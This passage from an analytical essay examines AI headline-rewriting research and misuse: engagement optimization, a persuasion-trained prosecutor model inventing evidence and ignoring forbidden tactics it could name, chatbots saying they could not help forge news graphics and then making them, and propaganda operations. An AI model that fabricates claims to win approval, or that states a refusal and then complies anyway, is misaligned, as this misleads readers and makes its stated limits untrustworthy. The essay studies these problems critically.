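| Skeptics | +10 points (*p* = 0.014) | +6 points (*p* = 0.157) |
| Believers | +1 point (*p* = 0.708) | −4 points (*p* = 0.265) |
| Skeptics' change minus believers' change | 9 points (*p* < 0.001) | 10 points (*p* < 0.001) |

The last row shows the interaction between belief and treatment, which the team had named in advance as the main outcome. It was significant in all eight versions of the analysis, so rewriting almost certainly increased the headlines' appeal to skeptics relative to their appeal to believers.

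A relative gain can overstate how much more interested skeptics became, because part of it can come from believers losing interest. For bookmarks, 4 of the 10 points come from a drop among believers. Bago and colleagues write that the method doesn't reduce engagement among the usual audience, and that drop may well be chance. But the skeptics' 6-point gain may be chance too, so the abstract's statement that the new headlines "led to more bookmarks and more upvotes" overstates the evidence for bookmarks.

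The difference between the groups is easier to establish because both saw the same headlines, so the quirks of particular headlines largely cancel out. Any finding about whether rewriting helps skeptics at all depends much more on which 28 articles happened to remain in the study. The team estimates that reliably testing for a 6-point effect on bookmarks would require about 1,000 skeptics and 350 headlines.

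Upvotes and bookmarks measure different things. The instructions described an upvote as a judgment that a post contributes positively to the community, and explained that it would make the post more visible. Someone can upvote a pleasant headline about birds and turbulence without wanting to read the article. A bookmark is a better sign that someone wants to read it, but the evidence from bookmarks is weaker.

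The gains nearly vanish across the whole sample. In their supplement, Bago and colleagues estimate that a participant with average beliefs bookmarked the rewritten headlines about 1 point less often and upvoted them 2 to 3 points more often. Neither change was significant. A newspaper that replaced its climate headlines for everyone might therefore attract different readers but no more of them in total. Among the most skeptical participants, who rated the threat from climate change at 25 or less out of 100, upvotes rose by 17 points and bookmarks by 11, though the rise in bookmarks was just short of significance. Bago and colleagues also report a very strong effect on Republican skeptics and none on Democratic skeptics, who were already more interested in the original headlines.

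The best evidence about how the method works comes from comparing headlines. The more a rewrite had raised expected agreement in the earlier group of 302 skeptics, the more it raised upvotes and bookmarks in the main experiment, with correlations of about 0.7 (1 is a perfect match). Lower expected regret predicted the gains about equally well, but expected good or bad feelings did not predict them reliably. The pattern is more convincing because the two sets of ratings came from different people. Skeptics seem to have been put off mainly by the prospect of an article they would disagree with.

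### Regret and beliefs after reading

After bookmarking ten articles, each participant read one of them in full. The software always picked one about climate. Every participant had bookmarked at least one climate article, since only nine of the available articles were about something else.

The team wanted to know whether skeptics would feel deceived. Overall, participants who had seen rewritten headlines trusted the articles as much as the others did and were no more likely to reverse an upvote. But in two of four versions of the analysis, rewriting increased regret about the bookmark among skeptics relative to believers. In the version that divides people into these two groups, the coefficients imply that skeptics' regret was higher by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a small effect.

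Bago and colleagues suspect that the new headlines drew skeptics into gloomier articles than they would otherwise have picked. When their analysis included a score for how negative each article was, the effect of the headlines on regret was no longer significant. They call this explanation speculative. It is also consistent with the possibility that skeptics felt tricked, because people resent finding an alarming article under a cheerful headline.

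At the end, participants saw their earlier answers about climate change and could revise them. On scales from 0 to 100, they moved toward the scientific consensus by an average of 1.2 points on whether climate change is happening, about the same on whether humans cause it, and 2.4 points on whether it is a threat. The shift was no larger or smaller for people who had seen rewritten headlines. Bago and colleagues warn that the shift may not last and that some participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

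Rewriting can therefore change beliefs only by getting more people to read. Suppose the 7-point gain in bookmarks is real, and everyone who bookmarks an article reads it. A rewritten headline would then bring in seven more readers for every hundred skeptics who saw it. If each of those seven moved by one or two points, the average for the hundred would move by about a tenth of a point. The effects of many headlines over several years might add up to a noticeable change, but nobody has tested that.

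Bago and his colleagues also worry that a platform would need sensitive data to send the new headlines only to likely skeptics. Even well-meant rewriting may look manipulative, and skeptics who noticed it could take it as proof that somebody was targeting them for their views. Circulating both versions side by side would avoid the privacy problem, but believers would then see headlines that may interest them less.

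### Steering each word

A prompt gives its author little control over how attractive the model makes a headline. *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait*, by Yehudit Aperstein and three colleagues, sets this numerically instead. Its method adapts FUDGE (Future Discriminators for Generation), which Yang and Klein introduced in 2021.

FUDGE leaves the language model as it is and intervenes each time the model is about to choose a word. A classifier looks at the unfinished headline with a candidate word added, and estimates the probability that the finished headline will have some desired property. The method then multiplies the model's own probability for that word by the classifier's estimate:

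$$P(y \mid x, a) \propto P(y \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, y),$$

where $x$ is the headline so far, $y$ is the candidate word and $a$ is the property.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model has written "Eastbrook Inspectors" and gives the next word "Find" a probability of 0.30 and "Stunned" a probability of 0.20. The classifier puts the probability of the desired property, that the headline is not clickbait, at 0.9 after "Find" and 0.1 after "Stunned". Multiplying the two probabilities for each word gives 0.27 for "Find" and 0.02 for "Stunned", so "Find" goes from one and a half times as likely as "Stunned" to more than 13 times as likely.

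Aperstein and colleagues use two classifiers, which they call guides. One estimates how likely the unfinished headline is to be clickbait, $S_{\text{cb}}$. The other scores it for chosen techniques such as a curiosity gap, $S_{\text{pos}}$. Up to a constant, the adjusted score for a word is

$$\log P(y \mid x) + \lambda_{\text{pos}} S_{\text{pos}} - \lambda_{\text{neg}} S_{\text{cb}}.$$

An editor could turn up $\lambda_{\text{pos}}$ for a livelier headline or $\lambda_{\text{neg}}$ for a more sober one, with no new training.

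This formula steers less strongly than the original FUDGE because it subtracts the clickbait probability itself, which never exceeds 1. At $\lambda_{\text{neg}} = 1$, the setting used in the paper's examples, it divides the odds of a word with a clickbait probability of 1 by only about 2.7, relative to a word with a probability of 0. In the Eastbrook example, the clickbait guide alone would make "Find" about 3.3 times as likely as "Stunned". If the model strongly favors a sensational word, the guide will often fail to prevent its use.

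### Good and bad uses of the same technique

The system rests on the idea that clickbait differs from a good headline in degree. Aperstein and colleagues list ten techniques and describe an acceptable and an unacceptable use of each. Three of them, in paraphrase, are:

| Technique | Acceptable use | Clickbait |
|---|---|---|
| Information gap | Reveals part of the story but keeps the main fact | Holds back essential facts to force a click |
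| Emphasis | Matches the strength of the wording to the event | Overstates importance or certainty beyond the article |
| Question | Raises a real uncertainty without assuming an answer | Implies something false or exaggerates the stakes |

The table would be a useful checklist for an editor. Under the first row, "Eastbrook's Water Supply Is Clean, So Where Did the Lead Come From?" is acceptable, while "What Inspectors Found in Eastbrook's Water" is clickbait. But some pairs differ in more than degree. A question that implies something false isn't a stronger version of an honest question, and reducing its intensity won't necessarily remove the falsehood.

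The training data departs further from the table, because it included no headlines that used a technique acceptably. The team took neutral headlines from the news agency Reuters and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, turn each into clickbait with one to three of the techniques. Both guides learned from these neutral and clickbait headlines, so the guide meant to encourage good engagement also learned to recognize clickbait techniques. The two guides therefore push in nearly opposite directions, one toward clickbait and the other away from it.

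The clickbait guide almost perfectly separated neutral headlines from clickbait in examples not used in training. Aperstein and colleagues say this is to be expected with such artificial data. Reuters wrote all the neutral headlines and one AI model wrote all the clickbait, so the guide could have done well partly by detecting their styles. Neither guide uses the article as input, so neither can assess whether a headline is faithful to it.

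The results consist of five headlines, each rewritten with and without the clickbait guide. The paper concludes that the guide makes headlines more restrained and more faithful, but some of the examples suggest the opposite. A Reuters headline about Apple and a government rift over encryption policy became, without the guide, "What is Behind the Apple Case: A Deepening Divide on Encryption Policy." With the guide, it opened with "Behind Closed Doors" and ended with "Encryption Secrets", hinting at secrecy that the original doesn't mention. Another original reported that Lockheed Martin had won a $450 million Pentagon contract. With the guide, this became "Lockheed Martin Lands Lucrative Pentagon Deal: But at What Cost to Taxpayers?", which omits the $450 million figure.

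Aperstein and colleagues did not test the headlines on real readers or ask judges to rate them, leaving both to future work. The system offers finer control than a prompt, but there is no evidence yet that its headlines attract readers or are accurate.

### Personas and predicted engagement

A persona prompt tells the model what kind of person to write as. Pillai, Fokkens and van Atteveldt (2025), in *Engagement-driven Persona Prompting for Rewriting News Tweets*, told models to write as a Dutch journalist with a degree and several years in digital media, who wanted more likes, retweets, quotes and replies "while maintaining factual integrity". The models rewrote Dutch newspapers' tweets in formal, factual and casual styles.

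Some versions of the prompt included feedback from a classifier, which the team had trained on 10,000 tweets to predict whether a tweet would be in the top quarter for likes, retweets, quotes and replies, relative to the newspaper's number of followers. After a model rewrote a tweet, the classifier labelled the result "high" or "low", and the model tried again with that label in its prompt. The label resembles the rewards in earlier systems, except that it is added to the prompt and doesn't change the model itself.

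The best combination was GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, with both the persona and the feedback. It moved 67% of tweets from low to predicted high engagement in the casual style, 57% in the formal style and 56% in the factual one. But the classifier that gave the feedback also produced these figures, so they may partly reflect GPT-4o adapting its rewrites to that classifier's scoring. Pillai and colleagues acknowledge that the predictions are speculative until somebody tests them on a real audience.

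Two Dutch speakers compared 150 of the rewritten tweets with the originals and gave them an average of 4.3 out of 5 for keeping the meaning. They also noticed that casual rewrites often ended with a comment, such as "how cool is that?" One tweet reported that a Russian discount store was opening in Belgium while the war in Ukraine continued. The casual version added "Strange, right?" This comment changes no facts but turns a news item into an expression of opinion, and a rater could still reasonably give the rewrite a high score for meaning. Pillai and colleagues warn that a system built for engagement may favor sensationalism over journalistic values, and they let the journalist decide whether to use a rewrite.

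Small edits can also make a headline less accurate. *Headlines You Won't Forget* (2026) examined automatically inserting pronouns into existing headlines, and raters found many of the revisions inaccurate.

Newer research tries to base personas on what readers have clicked. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) uses records from Upworthy, a viral news site that tested different headlines for the same story with the same picture. A model receives pairs of headlines, with the one that won more clicks listed first, and describes the kind of reader who would have produced those results. Models given these descriptions then predict the winners of other pairs. Comparing headlines for the same story avoids the weakness of training on comment counts, where a headline could do well because the event was more exciting, but click counts still don't measure accuracy.

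A good headline may also matter less than the story that follows it. Researchers at Temple University used language models to rewrite whole news stories from an Indian publisher, changing their narrative structure, emotional flow and reading difficulty, and tested them on more than 500 people. They concluded that the way a story is told is what catches and holds readers' attention, according to Poynter's *New study suggests readers care more about story structure than headlines* (2026). Headlines still matter, because people have to open a story before its structure can affect them. But a fact-checker who rewrites only the headline of a dull correction may quickly lose the readers the new headline attracts.

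## The case that training for attention produces false claims

Truth limits what a headline can contain. Of all the headlines a model could write for an article, only some are faithful, and the most attractive of those can't beat the most attractive headline overall. If $H$ is the set of all possible headlines, $F$ is the set of faithful ones and $a(h)$ is the attractiveness of headline $h$, then

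$$\max_{h \in F} a(h) \le \max_{h \in H} a(h).$$

A little training may do no harm, because a dull headline can easily be improved without making it false. Once the model writes well, it is harder to make accurate headlines more appealing but still easy to make false ones that are. For example, inspectors in Eastbrook found lead in three homes. "Lead Found in 30 Eastbrook Homes" is more alarming, and someone scrolling past can't tell that the number is wrong. If 30 wins more approval than three, a model rewarded for approval will learn to write 30, even if its developers didn't intend it to. Critics call this optimization pressure and conclude that the harder developers train a model to attract readers, the more it will invent.

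The inequality is certain, but it says nothing about how soon a model runs out of faithful improvements. Only experiments can show that.

### Training a model to win likes

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to write sales pitches, campaign speeches and social media posts. The title refers to competitive success that a model achieves by sacrificing honesty or safety. In the social media task, which is the closest to headline rewriting, the model wrote a post about a news article from CNN or the Daily Mail, with instructions to aim for the most likes "while staying faithful to the facts". El and Zou used 1,024 articles for training and another 1,024 for testing.

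GPT-4o-mini simulated the readers by playing 20 characters, each with a short biography, and choosing which of two posts each character would like. It was given the posts without the article, so it couldn't check their claims against it.

El and Zou tried two training methods on two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. In rejection fine-tuning, the model writes two posts for an article and the 20 readers vote. The procedure discards the loser and trains the model to make the winner more probable. Text feedback does the same, but also trains the model to predict what each reader wrote about the two posts. Unlike a vote, these comments can show which part of a post worked.

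Both methods made the posts more popular. With text feedback, Qwen's posts beat the untrained model's in 57.5% of comparisons, which is the 7.5% engagement boost given in the abstract. The share of Qwen's posts that counted as disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49, which is the abstract's 188.6% increase. For Llama, the share fell from 7.78% to 5.53%.

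El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The table gives the share of posts that counted as disinformation in each case.

| Model and simulated readers | Untrained | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, biographies | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Llama, biographies | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
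| Qwen, demographic profiles | 2.70% | 2.38% | 4.79% |
| Llama, demographic profiles | 5.86% | 4.39% | 5.66% |

All eight trained models were more popular than their untrained versions, but only three produced more disinformation, and five produced less. The 188.6% increase in the abstract is the largest of the eight changes in disinformation. El and Zou acknowledge that the disinformation measure depends on how they describe the audience, and they consider the increases in populist rhetoric and misleading sales pitches more robust.

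The untrained models had no contact with either audience, so the gap between Qwen's two starting rates, 1.66% and 2.70%, is presumably chance. The paper's margins of error don't include this kind of chance because they come from running the automatic judge three times. By the usual formula for proportions, Qwen's rise from 1.66% to 4.79% is still too large to be chance, while Llama's fall is borderline.

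### Where the invented numbers came from

The paper's example is a post about an article that reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan. The untrained model's post gave no figures. After rejection fine-tuning, the post correctly reported at least 78 dead and 180 injured. After text feedback, it reported 80 dead. That is unfaithful to the article, although it could be true, since the article said "at least 78".

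Readers may like posts with specific figures, and a model that uses more figures has more chances to get one wrong. Nothing in the example suggests that readers prefer 80 deaths to 78.

Some arithmetic supports this explanation. Suppose a share $p$ of the model's drafts contain an invented number, and such a draft beats a clean one with probability $q$. With two drafts per article, the share of winners containing an invented number is

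$$p^2 + 2p(1-p)q.$$

For $p = 0.0166$, this is 2.0% if inventions win 60% of the time, and only 3.3% even if they always win. But Qwen reached 3.97% with one method and 4.79% with the other. Unless Qwen's drafts were much worse for the training articles than for the test articles, or the starting rate of 1.66% was unusually low by chance, the trained models invented numbers more often than the posts they learned from, which readers' taste for invented numbers can't easily explain.

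Another possible cause is the kind of text the models trained on. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) fine-tuned models on posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and on a Reddit collection of the same size. Truthfulness fell about as much with both, which suggests that social media text can make a model less truthful even when nobody rewards it for approval. El and Zou do not report training a model on randomly chosen drafts instead of winning ones, which would have helped test this explanation.

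Exposure to social media text probably isn't the whole explanation. In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) trained a scorer to predict which Reddit comments would do well in users' votes, then used its scores as the reward in training six models. The models consistently did worse on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, even when they practiced on ordinary chat data with no Reddit text. Scott and Roberts take this as a sign that the reward itself makes models less accurate, whatever text they practice on.

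### What the disinformation measure covers

GPT-4o counted a post as disinformation only if it introduced numbers, statistics or other quantitative claims that were not in the article. This test would miss made-up quotations and motives, as well as headlines like the true but misleading one about lead in Eastbrook's tap water. The total amount of invention could be much higher than the table shows, and it could have changed in a different direction.

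El and Zou checked this measure by hand on 20 posts, ten flagged and ten clean, and agreed with it on nine of the ten in each group. That is reasonable agreement, but ten clean posts are too few to show how often GPT-4o wrongly flags clean posts, which make up more than nine in ten of all posts. If it wrongly flagged just 2% of them, those mistakes alone would exceed Qwen's starting rate.

The study's only human trial used sales pitches. After exclusions, 38 people compared product descriptions written by Llama before and after training with text feedback, and they chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). Simulated shoppers had favored that version by nearly the same margin, so what a model learns from simulated customers can carry over to real ones. But the participants only chose the description that made them more likely to buy, and nobody tested whether people like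 the trained models' news posts.

### Persuasion and accuracy in political conversations

Much larger experiments with people have found a similar tension between persuasion and accuracy. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, also published in *Science*) reports experiments in which 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a given position on one of 707 political issues. The team measured persuasion by comparing people's opinions afterwards with those of a control group. An AI system with web search rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations, and on a sample its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

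Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but several changes that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate:

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| A second model picks the reply it predicts will persuade most (open models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o replaces its August 2024 version | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
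| Training on the most persuasive earlier conversations (open models) | No significant change | +4.9 points |

Telling a model to rely on facts and evidence was the most persuasive of eight strategies. It moved opinions by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. But only 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate when it was told to rely on facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the conditions the researchers predicted would be most persuasive, the models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation and 30% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16% across all conditions.

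The last row of the table is awkward for critics, because the method closely resembles rejection fine-tuning and improved accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues also found some evidence that falsehoods are a by-product of persuasion, not its cause. A large Llama model told to use fabricated information made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims did not add to persuasion once the team controlled for the total number of claims. People seem to have responded to the amount of information, and the models made more mistakes when they supplied more of it.

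That fits the Quetta example and gives some reason to expect a smaller problem in headlines, which have room for only one or two claims. But a false number can harm a reader who believes it just as much when it is a by-product as when it is what made the post attractive.

### Instructions without a reward for faithfulness

Supporters of rewriting can reply that El and Zou told their models to be truthful but never rewarded them for it. In rejection fine-tuning, the quantity that training lowers is

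$$L = -\log P(\text{winning post} \mid \text{article}),$$

and the winner depends entirely on readers who lack the article. A post with the right death toll and one with the wrong toll earn the same credit if they are equally popular. On this reading, the experiment shows what happens when developers optimize without verification. HonestBait does include a faithfulness score in its reward, so the result doesn't directly apply to it.

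An instruction to be accurate can work well on its own when the model hasn't been trained toward a conflicting goal. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had GPT-4o discuss conspiracy theories with people who were unsure about them. When it argued against the theory, belief fell by about 13 points out of 100. Adding an instruction to use only accurate claims did not significantly change this result, with belief falling by 11 points. When it argued for the theory, the same instruction reduced false claims from 22.8% to 5.9% and cut the effect on belief from about 12 points to under 5. The instruction therefore made little difference to persuasion when the truth supported the model's side, as it does for a fact-checker writing a correction.

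Competition can weaken instructions to be honest, even without training. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) had AI merchants compete for sales and tried six wordings of such an instruction. Under pressure to win, merchants given the instruction fabricated 43% to 93% of the time, compared with 82% to 99% without it. The only wording that helped much warned of a penalty to the merchant's reputation, and it worked on only some models.

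Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, come closest to repeating El and Zou's experiment with a penalty for dishonesty. They trained small Qwen models to act as prosecutors in historical cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Each case had a fixed list of evidence, so a judge model could identify invented evidence, much as a checker can compare a headline with its article. At first, the models were rewarded almost entirely for how far they moved a simulated juror toward conviction. Against a juror who began 10% convinced, training raised the smaller model's average gain from 49 points to 86, and its inventions from about one per case to more than six.

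The team then tried several remedies. Listing the forbidden tactics in the prompt helped a little before training, but the benefit faded as training went on. Although the model's written reasoning identified which tactics were forbidden, the model still used them. Subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each forbidden tactic cut their number by more than half, but the juror's movement toward conviction then grew by only about a quarter over training. Most of the reduction was in tactics that pressured the juror, while false evidence and other distortions were harder to remove.

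These results support the reply, since changing the reward did far more than changing the instructions. They also support the critics, because the penalty made the models less persuasive and worked least well on falsehoods. Wei and colleagues also found that the models became worse at recognizing their own inventions as training continued, which is a problem for systems that verify their own work. Extra training made them almost perfect at recognizing inventions, but they still used forbidden tactics about as often. The same AI model served as juror and judge, so it remains unclear how human jurors would have responded.

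### The same task with and without a faithfulness reward

The direct way to settle the disagreement is to train a headline-writing model for attention with and without a reward for faithfulness. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) did much of this at Baidu, a Chinese technology company, in *Generate to Explore, Select to Exploit*. They trained Qwen3-14B to write several headlines for each item in a feed of articles and videos. The main reward was a predicted click rate, from a scorer trained on 8 million pairs of headlines with different click rates. They also rewarded headlines that a checking model judged factually consistent and safe.

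| Version | Faithfulness (entailment score) | Predicted-click score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only to imitate headlines with high click rates | 75.66 | 9.16 |
| Rewarded for predicted clicks and faithfulness | 80.17 | 11.38 |
| Rewarded for predicted clicks without faithfulness | 47.32 | 12.79 |

The entailment score collapsed when the model was trained without the faithfulness reward, much as critics would predict. Adding the reward made the model better than the imitation version on both entailment and predicted clicks, while keeping about three fifths of the gain in predicted clicks. This is the best evidence that a faithful headline can still be considerably more attractive. The collapse is also stronger evidence than El and Zou's that rewarding attention alone is dangerous, because faithfulness fell much further.

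But machines produced all the scores in that comparison, and a model can learn to score well with a weak checker without becoming more faithful. The click scores have the same weakness. Chen, Cheng and colleagues attribute the unconstrained version's higher score to the model exploiting biases in the click predictor, so that version's real advantage may be smaller than it looks.

They also tested the full system on a live feed with about 100 million daily users, where it raised the click rate by 2.57% and reading or viewing time by 0.87% compared with the original headlines. They take the increase in time as a sign that the headlines weren't clickbait. But if that figure is users' total time, it rose less than the click rate, so people may have spent slightly less time on each item they opened. The live test did not include the version without the faithfulness reward.

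HonestBait used human judges for a comparison like this, but only a handful from its own lab. A decisive experiment would use El and Zou's task and train four copies of the same model: one on randomly chosen drafts, one on readers' favorites, one on favorites with a faithfulness reward, and one on random drafts with that same reward. People without the article would choose which posts to open, and others would check the posts against the article for unsupported claims of every kind, including those without numbers. If the true rates of posts with such claims were 2% and 4% for two versions, about 1,100 posts from each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

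Critics should expect the faithfulness reward either to remove most of the added appeal or to leave more false claims than training on random drafts does, while supporters should expect most of the appeal to remain with no increase in false claims. Baidu's scores fit the supporters' prediction, but the prosecutor experiment suggests that the loss of appeal could be large.

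## The case that the same methods serve deception

El and Zou told their models to stick to the facts, so the invented numbers were accidental. But some people want a false headline. Chen and colleagues warn in their ethics statement that malicious users could have HonestBait, like other systems for attractive headlines, write "sensational headlines for fake news". The system might also mistake an offensive headline for one that readers would prefer. In response, they stress the faithfulness check and ask people not to abuse the system. Users can ignore that request, and the check helps only if the article is true and the user wants an honest headline.

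### Why a faithfulness check doesn't stop a liar

A faithfulness score compares a headline only with its article, whether or not the article is true. Rewarding a model for faithfulness therefore pushes it toward repeating any false claims the article makes. Suppose somebody invents an article claiming that Eastbrook's inspectors found poison in every home and hid the results. "Eastbrook Hid Poison in Every Home's Water" should score better than "Eastbrook's Water Supply Is Clean", because the first headline agrees with the article and the second contradicts it.

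A user can also leave out the faithfulness scorer. This might not make the headlines more tempting, since HonestBait's judges found them slightly less attractive without it. But those headlines were for true articles, and someone who has written a false article to suit their purpose has little reason to remove the check anyway.

The other methods also work whether or not a story is true. A forward reference can make a reader as curious about an invented event as about a real one. Bago and colleagues had Llama 3 write climate headlines that wouldn't put off skeptics, and a seller of fake cures might tailor headlines in the same way to avoid putting off people who trust their doctors. Llama 3's training data includes facts about the world, so it might flag a famous falsehood that HonestBait's classifier would miss, but that data can't cover something that supposedly happened this morning.

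*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019) introduced Grover, a model that writes news articles. In one example, its developers gave Grover the headline of a propaganda article from the website Natural News and had it write a new article in the style of the Huffington Post. Grover also rewrote the headline to match that style. People who rated such articles found Grover's propaganda more trustworthy than propaganda written by people.

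The kind of entailment classifier that HonestBait uses to keep inventions out can also help to produce falsehoods. In *Faking Fake News for Real Fake News Detection*, Huang, McKeown and colleagues (2022) had a model replace sentences in real articles to create realistic disinformation for training detectors. They used an entailment classifier to make sure that the new sentences did not follow from the originals.

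### Small models that write fake headlines on request

Deceivers don't need HonestBait or an account with an AI company to generate fake headlines, because some small language models run on a PC with a good graphics card. McCutcheon and Brogly (2025) tested 14 such models in *Do small language models generate realistic variable-quality fake news headlines?* They asked each for 1,000 "low-quality" fake headlines (over-the-top or unrealistic) and 1,000 "high-quality" ones that readers could mistake for real news.

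The models refused 19 of the 28,000 requests, 15 for low-quality headlines and only 4 for the more deceptive kind. A headline took about a fifth of a second on average, so one machine could produce the whole collection in roughly an hour and a half.

This compliance is less alarming than it sounds. The instructions described the headlines as fictional, and a satirist or novelist might make the same request. Many of the results were about aliens and miracle cures. One of the "high-quality" examples has a town council voting for water conservation, which would be false but hardly dangerous. But another has the World Health Organization calling for immediate action over a superbug in New Zealand cattle, which could do real damage to farmers.

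McCutcheon and Brogly then tested two existing classifiers that had been trained, on mostly human-written headlines, to separate those of highly rated news sites from those of poorly rated ones. The classifiers had to identify which of the two kinds of headline the model had been asked to write, and their reported accuracies ranged from 35.2% to 63.5%. Because every headline in the test was fake and machine-written, these figures don't measure how well the classifiers detect falsehood or AI writing.

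DistilBERT, a fine-tuned language model, was the better classifier, with an accuracy between 54.1% and 63.5% depending on which model had written the headlines. The other classifier, which combines the votes of many simpler ones, scored between 35.2% and 48.5%, worse than random guessing. Both ranges leave out two Gemma models, which kept repeating the same headlines. Both classifiers labelled most headlines low quality. Across all 14 models, DistilBERT recognized 86% of the low-quality headlines but only 38% of the high-quality ones. The paper's totals for the weaker classifier imply an accuracy of 55%, even though it scored below 50% on each model's headlines, so some of those numbers must be wrong.

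McCutcheon and Brogly conclude that the headlines didn't closely resemble human writing, so statistical methods might identify them. They may be right, but the scores would also be low if an expert's rating of a website were only weakly related to the wording of its headlines. A direct test would have a classifier or a person sort a mix of human and machine headlines. The refusal count is a more reliable result and matters more to the dual-use question.

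### Misuse outside the laboratory

DCWeekly was a website with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. In September 2023, it began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite articles from other publications. Its operators sometimes published their instructions to the model by mistake, revealing that they had told it to write with a particular political slant. In *Generative Propaganda* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2025), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues found that the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects after the switch. In a survey experiment, readers found the later articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

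The model helped the propagandists produce more at about the same quality, which is valuable to anyone paying writers, but it didn't make individual articles more convincing. The comparison covers one site before and after a date, so something else, such as the budget or the staff, may have changed at the same time. Still, this was a working propaganda site, and it used the model mainly for rewriting.

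*Fake-Journalisten* (Wannenmacher, 2026) describes OpenAI's findings about a later influence operation from Iran, which used ChatGPT and seven invented journalists to place almost 100 pieces in real online outlets. Readers of those outlets would not have seen an odd-looking website that might have made them suspicious.

Journalists at CORRECTIV, a German investigative newsroom, tested how readily chatbots help with a simpler kind of forgery. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Meta AI for social media posts that looked like those of real news organizations and carried one of eight false claims, such as the German chancellor's resignation. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Gemini built fake news graphics, only Meta AI refused* summarizes the results from August 2026:

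| Chatbot | What it did |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Made most of the fakes at once and the rest after simple workarounds; the most convincing results |
| Gemini | Complied more directly, and also imitated the New York Times and the BBC, but with visible errors |
| Copilot | Imitated the German news program Tagesschau, always with a small "AI-Generated" label |
| Meta AI | Made something in only one case, and refused to include the false claim |

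In one run, ChatGPT said it couldn't help present an unsupported claim as a real outlet's news, then produced the picture anyway. It imitated Tagesschau and the tabloid Bild but not the New York Times or the BBC, and OpenAI didn't explain the difference. In a follow-up by CORRECTIV's Swiss team, however, ChatGPT at first refused to imitate the New York Times but, after repeated requests, made a post in the paper's design announcing that Russia had declared war on Switzerland, according to *KI-Test* (Niederhäuser, 2026).

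CORRECTIV warns against treating its test as a verdict on the four models, because other prompts or outlets could give different results. Refusals also vary with the kind of output. Wannenmacher (2026), in *KI-Modelle widersprechen Wahlmythen*, reports on a Brennan Center study of election misinformation. Chatbots rejected well-known election conspiracy theories in text, though they often got details wrong, while image generators still made convincing election fakes.

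People already circulate forgeries like this. In July 2026, a false Tagesschau report about a Russian link to an attack on Berlin's Christopher Street Day parade spread on TikTok, X, Instagram and Facebook. CORRECTIV's fact-checkers found that somebody had apparently made it with ChatGPT. Florian Tramér, a computer scientist at ETH Zurich, told the Swiss team that news organizations are fairly helpless once such pictures are on social media, because many people see them before a platform takes them down.

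These cases are doubtful evidence about headline rewriting. One of the Swiss team's fakes has a headline that translates as "Climate change not real – new analysis causes a stir", under the logo of the public broadcaster SRF. The logo and the claim are mainly what make it deceptive, and producing it didn't require training a model on curiosity gaps.

### How much of the AI-made material does harm

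*AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, written by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact with the University of Westminster, tries to assess the consequences by examining 112 items that people in the UK saw tens of millions of times between January 2025 and March 2026. The researchers judged that 94 of the items created a substantively false or misleading understanding and that the other 18 were only narrowly inaccurate.

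It then assessed whether each item could cause or contribute to specific harms such as violence, fraud losses or damage to health. It found substantive potential for this in 46 items (41%) and little or none in the other 66, so both sides can use these figures.

The percentages describe only this sample, which Full Fact calls a snapshot. The "potential" for harm is an assessment of what could happen, not a count of people hurt. The items were videos, audio, images and false statements by chatbots, so the study provides no direct evidence about headlines.

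### Whether deceivers are short of material

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation Reloaded?* that fears about AI and misinformation are overblown because demand and distribution limit misinformation far more than supply does. False stories were already plentiful and cheap to produce before language models. A fairly small group of people consumes most of them, largely because they want to, and publishing a thousand more won't by itself attract readers. Improving the quality of false stories may not make them much more effective either, since crude fakes already work on people inclined to believe them. Personalized falsehoods require data about the audience and a way to reach it.

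DCWeekly fits the argument fairly well, since the model increased the site's output but left its persuasiveness about the same. But the supply of AI-made falsehoods has grown since 2023, and checking them now takes up much of fact-checkers' time. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) reports that nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks is AI-generated. There may be more falsehood in total, or people may now use AI to make fakes they would once have made by hand. The Iranian operation is harder to reconcile with the argument made by Simon and his colleagues, because its invented journalists used AI-assisted writing to get distribution.

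Simon, Altay and Mercier's argument also fits headline tools less well than tools that write whole articles. A headline rewriter adds no new stories. If it works, it helps an existing story reach more people, and they consider distribution scarce.

What matters then is who gains more from it. Let a correction's headline have attractiveness $c$ before rewriting and $c^*$ afterwards, and let the false story's headline go from $f$ to $f^*$. If both sides use the tool, the correction catches up only if

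$$c^* - c > f^* - f.$$

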